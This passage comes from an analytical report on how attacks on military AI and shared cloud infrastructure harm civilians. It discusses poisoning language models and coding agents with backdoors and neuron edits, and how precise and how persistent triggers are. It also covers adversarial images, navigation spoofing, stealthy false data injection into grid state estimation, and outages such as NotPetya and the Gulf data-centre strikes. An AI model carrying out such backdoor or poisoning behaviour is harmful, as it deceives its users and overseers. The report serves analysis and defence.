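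Lai and colleagues came closer to that second case. The outside server in their experiment inserted a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer into its answers, and one of the two models learned to repeat it. Mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% on questions outside the training set, even when the model did not consult the server. When the researchers replaced the recommendation with insecure code, the insecure share of the model's code rose from 6% to 72%. The other model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the recommendation as an advertisement and did not copy it. False claims and bad practices can evidently pass from one system's output into another's training. A backdoor with a rare trigger should be less likely to spread this way, because a poisoned model's ordinary output would seldom contain the trigger.

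The remaining route is shared repositories, the websites where developers post models and datasets for others to download. Microsoft's security researchers examined this route in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. This could affect people who may never use AI, because programmers use coding agents to write software for them. If a military contractor and a hospital's software supplier downloaded the same checkpoint, both could be running the attacker's code.

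An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small processing units inside a model, could give a capable agent a backdoor. The technique requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). It tampers with a finished model rather than poisoning its data, but the person who downloads the model faces the same problem. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot such edits.

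Figures for how long poison persists in repositories are harder to find. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which a malicious adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model's behaviour, kept its backdoor after users merged it with harmless adapters. Hershkovitz writes that a single poisoned release can compromise hundreds of downstream systems, but this describes a possibility and isn't based on a count of victims from an actual release.

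### Does poison aimed at an army stay there?

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data "rarely stays confined to a single military system", because military and civilian organisations mix, reuse and share datasets. White contrasts this with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has few consequences for civilians. (White's main concern is that states will do most of their poisoning in peacetime, before international humanitarian law applies.) Bresnick and Probasco similarly argue that military reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible strategy, which could have profound implications for civilian uses of data.

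The experiments on public datasets and base models support White's reasoning, but not the word "rarely". White gives no count of cases, and some military data are closed. An army might train a target-recognition model on its own radar recordings, kept on a classified network. An opponent would probably need an insider to poison them. Conti's proposal for covert US poisoning, published by the Lieber Institute, describes using a compromised engineer as the hardest and riskiest method but also the most likely to succeed. The poison would stay in the army's own models unless the army passed the recordings to an ally, or to a contractor that also sells to civilians.

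The closed dataset may not be the system's only training data, however. If the army used its recordings to adapt a commercial base model, the finished tool would also depend on the public data used to train that model. An opponent who could not reach the recordings might corrupt the public data instead, and the harm would then spread as White describes.

Poisoning a military model's training data can kill civilians even if they share no data, software or servers with the army. Conti wants an adversary's models to misidentify military vehicles. A model that no longer recognises a tank might also mistake a bus for a troop carrier, which would put the passengers in danger. An estimate of civilian harm should count this risk separately from the risk that poisoned data spreads to civilian systems.

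The narrow trigger that Conti proposes might also contain an attack, and Hu and colleagues provide some support for this. Their poisoned agents never issued the command on one set of ordinary prompts, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on another. In the 250-document study, phrases that resembled the trigger for switching languages caused no notable switching either.

Lai and colleagues found triggers to be less precise. When their experiment used a trigger, Claude Haiku 4.5 still consulted the outside server on about 7% of prompts that did not contain it. They also tried nine triggers on the other model, and false activation rates ranged from zero to 29%. An attacker could measure this rate on a test model, but would not know whether it held for the army's model or for a civilian one trained on the same data.

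A trigger can also be broader than the examples that taught it. Hu and colleagues used a company's name in a file path as one of their triggers. After the first clean stage of training, the backdoor fired 92.2% of the time on paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% of the time on paths that had not. They intended this, but if an attacker chose a defence supplier's name as the trigger, the supplier's civilian customers might set off the backdoor too.

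All of these triggers were pieces of text. A military planner might prefer a visual trigger, such as the outline of a particular vehicle, and the text experiments are a poor guide to how often an ordinary lorry would look enough like that vehicle to set it off.

A narrow trigger reduces the number of wrong answers, but not the number of organisations that hold a corrupted model. Once someone discovers the backdoor, a hospital with an affected model may well switch it off while it investigates. Staff would then lose the service because of a backdoor that had never been triggered there.

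### What states are known to have done

No state is publicly known to have poisoned another country's military model. Conti's post is a proposal, and the Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare" is doctrine. Hershkovitz presents four cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a military model:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through what they wrote to it.
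- In 2023, manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a widely used image dataset, showed how small changes could enter large training collections.
- The warfarin study concerned a clinical model.
- The Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation, put manipulated material into open sources of knowledge.

Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents in public model repositories to a grey zone of state-aligned companies and contractors. This claim needs better support, because Hershkovitz cites technical papers, surveys and a law journal article for it rather than investigations of particular incidents.

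The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Attackers design backdoors to stay hidden, and an army that found one would have good reasons not to disclose it. An army might also mistake a backdoor's effects for an ordinary software fault.

The Pravda network is the closest documented example. Hershkovitz reports that its material has reached several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training and chatbots may retrieve it to answer questions. OODA Loop's *Information integrity is a national security must* describes Russian campaigns as increasingly intended to make future models learn false claims. It is a commentary that relies on other people's reporting, so it is not strong evidence of the organisers' intent.

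If a chatbot finds a false article online and repeats it, the model has not changed, and the problem ends when the article disappears or the chatbot stops using it. If a developer trains a model on the article, the false claim may remain after the article is gone. But the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that later training would remove much of a planted preference, at least in models of the sizes they tested, so retrieval may be the more immediate danger.

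A campaign that plants false content for public chatbots to pick up is usually aimed at civilians, so the harm to them is not collateral damage. The same content could also reach a military analyst whose AI system searches the pages where it appears.

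## False inputs and signals that civilian systems also receive

An opponent can deceive an AI system with false camera images, meter readings and satellite positions, as well as false articles. The delivery method determines whether civilian systems also receive the false input. A forged report sent to one army's planning tool reaches nobody else, while a false satellite signal reaches every receiver in range.

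### Small changes that alter a model's answer

Researchers treat a model as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). An adversarial input adds a small change δ, chosen so that the output changes:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where the size of δ is at most ε

The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In tests on images, researchers often set it at 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel can change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For example, an attacker could alter a photograph of a bus so slightly that people still see the same bus, but the model classifies it as a troop carrier.

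False inputs can mislead even a model that performs well on average. The legal scholar Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that such a model may rely on irrelevant or imperceptible features of its input, so a bumper sticker might confuse it even if heavy snow does not.

In the best-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed pattern. Google's image classifier labelled photographs of it "rifle" with around 90% certainty, even after the researchers turned it over. Such objects don't fit the formal definition perfectly because people can often see the pattern, so the attacker relies on them not finding it suspicious.

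Newer models have the same weakness. Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, usually use a vision encoder to convert each image into numbers. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested several encoders with changes of up to 8/255. The original version of CLIP, a widely used encoder, was severely vulnerable, and two earlier hardened versions had limited resistance. Encoders trained on large numbers of adversarial examples that combined images with text did better.

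Hardening a model against pixel changes can also make it worse at handling other misleading inputs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia and MaungMaung (2026) tested inputs that mislead a model without tampering with individual pixels, including images with misleading words placed in them and photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Hardened versions of CLIP sometimes did worse on these than ordinary versions. An army therefore can't assume that a vision system that scored well against pixel changes will cope with a word painted on a lorry. These studies concern general-purpose models, and a military system that also uses radar or infrared may fail in different ways.

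### Private and broadcast inputs

Only the target receives a forged report sent to a planning tool, so the report harms civilians only if somebody acts on the tool's wrong answer. A broadcast signal also reaches bystanders' equipment. The transmitter's operator can limit its power or point its antenna, but cannot choose which receivers in the area pick up the signal, so spillover is inherent in the method.

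An adversarial pattern displayed in public can reach many civilian systems, but it affects only those whose software has a particular weakness. Kwik describes how the Chinese company Tencent hid such a pattern in the picture on a roadside television screen in 2019, which caused passing Tesla cars to switch on their windscreen wipers. To estimate the harm from such a pattern, an assessor needs to know which models nearby civilians use. For a radio signal, the assessor needs to know who is in range and what kind of receiver they have.

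Attackers who use patterns also have trouble checking whether the patterns worked. They can deceive a system without breaking into it, but as Kwik notes, they often can't see what label the system has given an object. A pattern intended to hide a soldier might instead make the system identify the soldier as something else.

### How false satellite signals reach aircraft and ships

False satellite navigation signals are the best-measured kind of false broadcast, because aircraft and ships continually transmit their positions and outsiders can search that data for impossible positions. The target is usually a navigation receiver, which calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals without needing an AI model. The evidence therefore shows how far a false broadcast spreads and how civilians cope with it, but not how an AI system would respond.

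Navigation satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they arrive, so a stronger transmitter nearby can overpower them. Spoofing can give a receiver the wrong time as well as the wrong position. Armed forces use both jamming and spoofing to disrupt drones and missiles. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the air traffic control industry's trade body, CANSO, this also affects civil aircraft, though they are not the direct targets, particularly when they fly over or near conflict zones.

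Civilian receivers may be easier to deceive than those in weapons. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any signal except the original civilian one. Many ships also use only that signal, which is unencrypted. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal, so a spoofer could fail to divert a missile and still deceive a passing airliner.

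A false position affects other aircraft systems besides the cockpit map. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists false "pull up" warnings, loss of the collision-avoidance system and loss of data links with controllers. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes pilots climbing in response to false ground warnings without telling air traffic control, and more requests for controllers to guide aircraft by radar. In very severe cases, interference has also disrupted the flights that calibrate ground-based navigation aids, which pilots need when satellite navigation fails.

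The effects can also continue after an aircraft leaves the transmitter's range, so a map of that range can miss some of the places affected. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, by which time an airliner at cruising speed has travelled some 450 kilometres. *GNSS Related Events in Australia* (2026), a paper for the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, reports that aircraft that had met interference elsewhere arrived in Australian airspace with clocks five minutes wrong. Some of their automatic messages appeared to come from the future. The errors did not bring any aircraft too close together.

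Many mobile networks also depend on satellite time to coordinate their transmissions. Unlike aircraft, mobile masts do not broadcast the quality of their satellite reception, so outsiders have far less data on how often interference disturbs them. In June 2025, ministers from 13 European countries asked the European Commission for plans covering telecommunications as well as aviation and shipping.

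### How much interference there is

Aircraft in IATA's data-sharing programme lost their GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and 56.1 times in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. IATA says armed forces are the most significant source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation.

Incident reports have risen faster than these recorded signal losses. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) puts the increase in reports since 2023 at 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing, whereas the recorded loss rate rose about 43% over the same period. One likely reason is that a spoofed receiver still appears to have a signal, so counting lost signals misses much of the spoofing. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

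Reporting is also patchy. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), published by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, cites EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026) reports that ICAO's Asia-Pacific office said at a meeting in May 2025 that it had received no incident reports since the previous year. Airlines in Europe can now choose not to report jamming that didn't affect safety, so a future fall in reports might not mean less jamming.

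#### The Baltic

Russian interference with satellite navigation disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*). In April, the interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and more than 40% in some areas.

The interference continued in November 2026, affecting Dutch aviation on 9 November. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes that incident to a probable Russian ship. A larger wave from 21 to 23 November was strongest near Stockholm, the island of Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that interference forced a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio, in Finland, to climb again before landing on time from another direction.

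Investigators have not settled who caused the larger wave. Katola quotes a Danish naval officer who points mostly to Russia, and an analyst who thinks the signal came from a ship with its tracker switched off. Swedish authorities called the episode exceptional but said they lacked the evidence to blame any state, according to ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026).

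The motive determines whether the harm to civilians is collateral damage. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian systems in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, disrupt the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones. If that is their purpose, the effect on airliners is collateral. But Humphreys argues in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) that interference from places as far from the front as Kaliningrad is more likely to be offensive. If its purpose is to intimidate Russia's neighbours, the operators may intend to disrupt civilian flights.

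#### The Black Sea

EASA (2026) measures exposure using a signal-quality score from 0 to 11 that aircraft broadcast, with 7 as the boundary between good and bad. For each block of airspace, it calculates the share of aircraft whose score turned bad after a long enough period of good reception. Its worldwide ranking for the 30 days to 25 November 2026 put Ankara first, Sofia fourth and Bucharest fifth. Sofia and Bucharest had spoofing as well as jamming. These blocks extend well inland, and Ankara's reaches Turkey's southern borders, so the Black Sea can't account for all of the exposure.

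*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from ships, using the reported positions of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The study's software looked for ships that appeared to be on land, moved faster than 60 knots or jumped more than 5 kilometres from their expected course. It then checked whether other ships nearby had similar errors at the same time, because a faulty transmitter or a captain hiding a voyage would normally affect only one ship. It found 31 hotspots, including some in the Black Sea, and at least 22 of them showed strong evidence of spoofing.

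#### The Gulf and the Red Sea

Raymaker and colleagues also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. In October 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval office that warns merchant ships, reported interference with electronic charts, radar plotting and distress equipment in the Gulf and Red Sea (JMIC, 2025).

The war made the interference much worse. On 10 March 2026, the office counted more than 600 disruptions in the previous 24 hours, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites reports of suspected spoofing on more than 700 airliner flights in Gulf air corridors by that month. Interference at sea had eased by early May, when JMIC (2026) called it sporadic, but it was still recurring in late September. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*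 (Harding, 2026) reports that in November jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Ships in the strait also faced drones, projectiles, reported mines and a naval blockade, so the collapse in shipping there cannot be blamed on interference alone. The clearest recorded loss comes from the Red Sea, where the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground after spoofing in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Salvage and disruption cost millions of dollars. Raymaker and colleagues found the same false pattern at the same location in data from January 2025, so a warning might have been possible.

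### What navigation failures suggest about AI

Most of the disruption these sources record is modest given how many aircraft and ships receive false signals, probably mainly because crews have other ways to find their position. Pilots can use ground beacons and sensors that track the aircraft's own motion, and EASA says aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, although with less resilience. ICAO nonetheless treats interference as a contributing factor in three high-risk kinds of accident: flying into terrain, mid-air collision and loss of control. A civilian AI system with only one source for an important input would have no fallback.

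False positions can also enter other systems as data. In March 2026, tracking data falsely showed ships near the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards Hormuz. Energy analysts use these tracks to follow oil shipments, and Schuler reports that the analytics firm Kpler introduced extra checks to remove false crossings and port calls. An AI model that forecasts oil supply from the same tracks would count false tanker movements unless someone filtered them out.

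### False readings in electricity networks

Unlike false navigation signals, false readings from an electricity grid may reach only the grid operator, but everyone who depends on the operator's decisions bears the harm. For example, an opponent might corrupt readings to try to cut power to a military data centre that shares a substation with nearby homes.

Control-room software estimates the condition of a whole power grid from many meters, then checks whether their readings agree. If the meters on a line show 60 megawatts entering one end and 50 leaving the other, the software flags the mismatch, since ordinary losses are much smaller. But if someone changes both readings, and the related ones around them, to fit a different but physically possible flow, the readings agree and this check doesn't detect the change.

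The mathematics is short. In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the true condition of the network, H describes how it determines the readings, and e is measurement error. The software calculates an estimate x̂ and checks that the difference z − Hx̂ is small. If false data shift the readings by exactly Hc, the estimate moves by c and the difference stays the same:

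(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) demonstrated this on simulated networks with 9 to 300 connection points. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the network and control over enough readings, and trustworthy meters in well-chosen places can reveal the false readings. The simplified equation also only approximates how real networks behave.

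Power grids use AI mainly for load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will use so that operators can schedule power stations. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated attacks that falsified only the temperatures that forecasting models received from online weather services. They could push forecasts up or down without knowing the details of the model or the grid. In the simulations, this raised operating costs and could force operators to cut supply.

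The harm from a wrong forecast depends on the operator's reserve. Suppose a city will need 1,000 megawatts on a cold evening, but false temperatures make the model predict 920. With 100 megawatts in reserve, the operator covers the gap and pays more for the electricity. With only 50 megawatts, the city is 30 short, and the operator has to find more power quickly or disconnect some customers. If the false temperatures came from a public weather service, other utilities could make the same mistake that evening, and a neighbouring grid might have little power to spare.

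These results come from simulations. No publicly documented blackout has resulted from false data in an AI load forecast. In the best-known cyberattack on a grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers remotely, which didn't require corrupting a forecast.

### When a deceived system sends force towards civilians

A false input that only a military system receives can do more harm than any of these broadcasts if it changes where an army fires. Suppose an opponent feeds forged reports to an AI decision-support system, which then lists a power station as a command post. An analyst opens the entry and sees a fenced site with antennas and frequent vehicle traffic, which could be either a power station or a command post. A commander approves a strike. Workers at the station may die and a hospital that depends on it may lose electricity,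 even though the opponent never tampered with the station's own systems.

US commanders stress that people make the final decisions, but a person can only catch errors that are visible in the information they have. An operator watching clear video of a bus may recognise it, but one who sees only the label "troop carrier" on a map has no reason to object. Kwik describes how adversarial inputs could distort a remote operator's view of the battlefield so badly that they approve a strike on their own side's compound. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, adds that an opponent could use misleading prompts to make the language model in a decision-support system give bad advice.

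The opponent may not want civilians to die. One aim of deception that Kwik distinguishes is simply to draw fire away from one's own forces, in which case the opponent doesn't care whether the system shoots "a bus or a tree". In Kwik's historical example, which doesn't involve AI, Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports during the Second World War, presumably to protect military targets, and these led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods.

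No investigator has publicly traced a strike on civilians to an adversarial input, so the modern version of this danger remains a prediction. Rapid strikes would make it worse by leaving less time to check each target. On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds on average, though many people would have been working in parallel. Rechecking a suspected troop carrier helps only if someone has time to do it and can use a source the opponent hasn't falsified, such as a different sensor or a person who can see the road.

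## Outages of shared AI and cloud services

Outages are far better documented than attacks that poison a model's training data or feed it misleading inputs, because customers complain and companies publish explanations when a service goes down. But most documented outages involved ordinary software, networks and buildings, and only a few of those described here stopped an AI service.

### How loss of service spreads

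Some malware spreads on its own to any computer it can reach that has a weakness it can exploit, regardless of who owns the machine. Its developers can program it to check which system it is on before doing damage, as Stuxnet's developers did in their attack on Iranian centrifuges. Malware without such a check harms every machine it can enter.

An outage at a shared supplier can affect customers who have no connection with each other. If a company that turns doctors' dictation into written notes goes offline, many hospitals may lose the service at once, even though nothing is wrong with their own computers.

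A shared control layer, such as the control plane that the Cloud One hackers reportedly reached, can spread an outage even faster. One bad command from that layer can stop every machine it manages, including those that were working properly. The failure also slows repairs, because administrators normally use the same layer to start replacement machines.

Overload can then bring down services that survived the original fault. Suppose three data centres each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. If its work is split evenly between the other two, each would have to run at 105%, so they would slow down or fail as well. If all three had been running at 60%, the remaining two would have reached only 90% and could have carried the load.

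### How long the harm lasts

The harm to civilians can last much longer than the outage. Suppose a hospital needs to do 40 scans a day, can do 45 when its systems work, and can do only 10 on paper. A two-day outage leaves 60 scans undone. Once the systems return, the hospital catches up by 5 scans a day, so it needs another 12 days to clear the backlog. In general, the time needed to catch up is:

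t = T × (d − m) / (c − d)

Here T is the length of the outage, d is the daily demand, m is what staff can do by hand each day, and c is the normal daily capacity, which must be greater than d. If the hospital could do 25 scans a day by hand, it would need 6 days to catch up instead of 12. If it could do 55 a day with its systems working, it would need 4 days.

The formula covers only work that can wait. A patient who needs a scan within the hour may suffer permanent harm from a brief outage. The harm from an outage can also end before the outage does, if customers switch permanently to another service.

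### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released malware called NotPetya, apparently to cripple organisations in Ukraine. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for taxes. The malware then spread to other computers on company networks and made their data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

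In Ukraine, the malware disrupted banks, hospitals, airports and government offices, and workers at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to monitor radiation by hand. It also reached the worldwide networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. According to its chairman, staff working manually still handled about 80% of the usual volume.

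Patients in the United States were affected too. Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* quotes the Justice Department as saying that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. Heritage Valley later alleged in a lawsuit that the malware had arrived through the health system's connection to Nuance, which supplied medical dictation software. If so, the malware reached the hospitals through a supplier the attackers may never have considered.

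Three NotPetya victims, including Heritage Valley, together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion.

The losses also spread to firms whose computers the malware never infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced the effects from the companies that NotPetya hit to their customers, and found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. An estimate that counts only infected organisations would therefore miss most of the economic harm. Profits are a poor measure of harm in hospitals, though, because a postponed operation may cost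 a company very little.

### The Viasat satellite network

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the main target was the Ukrainian military, which used the network.

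The attackers entered the part of the network from which operators managed the modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. They did not need malware that copied itself from modem to modem. The satellite was undamaged. Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost their connections, and so did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, because the same management system controlled their modems.

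In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run automatically, but technicians could not monitor or reset them remotely. If a storm or a fault had stopped many of them at once, someone would have had to visit each site.

Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many of the modems no longer worked. By the end of March, the company had sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacements. Enercon took until the second half of April to reconnect about 95% of its turbines.

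The military benefit of the attack is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later said that the armed forces had relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite network as a backup. The attack may therefore have disrupted civilians in other countries for weeks while causing the Ukrainian army fairly little trouble.

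Neither NotPetya nor the Viasat attack targeted an AI system. But armed forces run AI over networks like Viasat's and on computers like Maersk's, and an attack on either could spread in the same way.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the closest case to the hospital example, in which an opponent shuts down a cloud region. Amazon divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and network connections. Customers can run copies of their systems in several zones in case one fails.

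#### How the UAE region failed

The first UAE zone failed on Sunday, 1 March, after a drone started a fire and the fire brigade cut the power, including the generators. This happened at 4:30 p.m. local time, according to Amazon's log, as summarised in webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the drones struck before sunrise. The log is probably more reliable on when customers lost service.

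At first, customers who had spread their systems across several zones kept running. But the tools for assigning network addresses began to fail throughout the region, so customers struggled to redirect their traffic to healthy machines. A second zone lost power later that day, and Amazon's main storage service, which can survive the loss of one zone, then failed often. Customers trying to move into the remaining zones were already competing for space, and now nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region.

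At its peak, the outage affected 109 Amazon services in the UAE region, according to Cyber Security News's *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. It fully disrupted 25 of them. One zone in Bahrain was also damaged in March, and losing a second in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

#### The civilian services

The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the delivery app Talabat, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa had outages or slow service. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reports that they were working again within days, as such companies moved to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's own website also went down, and its staff restored missing material by hand from local copies.

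The effect on banks is less clear. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours, while its branches, cash machines and web banking stayed open, according to Khan's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026), which also names three other banks whose customers had trouble. The bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming Amazon. In August, The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (2026) still described the link to the strikes as unclear. On 5 March the governor said in Central Bank of the UAE's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026) that banks were serving customers "without disruption nationwide", which is hard to reconcile with the banks' own notices.

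Open bank branches were less useful to people who rely on their phones for payments. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that thousands of manual workers depend on their phones to receive wages and send money home, but it does not say how many missed a payment.

Cisco's *Service outage in UAE region* (2026) records the loss of at least one AI-related service, AI Defense, which companies use to protect their AI applications. A company that depended on it would have had to run its AI without that protection or switch the AI off.

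#### Customers outside the region

The strikes also affected companies elsewhere. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, writes that many affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know that their computing ran through the region, but gives no count. The data company Snowflake warned that customers with accounts in the UAE region, who could be based anywhere, might be unable to sign in or use their data (Snowflake's *AWS*).

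Even so, most of the harm seems to have been local. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts the localised disruption with earlier Amazon software faults that caused outages around the world.

#### How long it lasted

Careem's customers lost service for days at most, but the data centres were down for much longer. On 30 April, Amazon still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company will next update its Bahrain customers in early 2027.

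Amazon said most customers had already set up elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Any customer without a copy has lost its data permanently, but nobody has published a list of those customers or of what they lost. The losses could matter a great deal in Bahrain, where the government had moved about 85% of its data to Amazon's local region, according to the company's publicity, though some or all of that data may have had copies abroad.

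#### Iran's reason and the military use of the sites

Fortune reports that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. This reason is odd because it implies that Iran did not already know that role. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces used the buildings, and suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf states and disrupt daily life. If so, some of the civilian harm was intended. Lawyers disagree about whether the strikes were lawful.

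Nobody outside the armed forces and Amazon seems to know whether military systems ran in the damaged data centers. When DefenseScoop asked Amazon for its article *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, a spokesperson referred it to the public status page. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive US government work in the United States, though contractors' data might have been in the damaged buildings. The strikes may therefore have had no military effect.

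The overlap between military and civilian use is better documented for the 11 March strike on an Iranian data centre linked to Bank Sepah. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the centre held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. The strike disrupted military pay and reportedly shut down online banking, at least temporarily.

It is also unknown how many civilians in the Gulf were affected, or whether anyone was physically harmed because a service failed. SMEX, a Lebanon-based digital rights organisation, says the civilian impact is hard to assess partly because most information about data centres is about their business or their environmental effects.

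#### What a cyberattack on the same sites could do

If intruders had shut down the same two UAE zones through software, the first day would probably have looked much the same to Careem and its customers. But Amazon could have restarted undamaged servers far sooner than it could rebuild a burnt building, unless the intruders had also deleted the data and its backups. An intruder in a control layer might also reach other regions, whereas drones damage only the buildings they hit. The strikes are therefore a reasonable guide to which local services would fail in a software attack, but a simple shutdown would probably be shorter and might spread further.

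### Accidental failures

Accidents show how far a fault in shared software can spread when nobody is trying to spread it or keep it away from civilians.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start properly and so could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, and it took until 29 July for the number of machines running its software online to return to about 99% of its usual level.

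The delay was worst where one failed system held up many others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the changes. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of network disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could measure. Some affected services gave staff access to patient records or scans. CrowdStrike disputes the findings, and the researchers did not confirm the cause at each hospital.

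The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began when two automated processes in the company's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and left a database service with an empty entry in the internet's address system. The database still worked, but other software could no longer find it. Engineers corrected the entry in under three hours, but by then the system that assigns customers' work to physical servers had fallen too far behind to recover by itself. Full service took about 15 hours to return.

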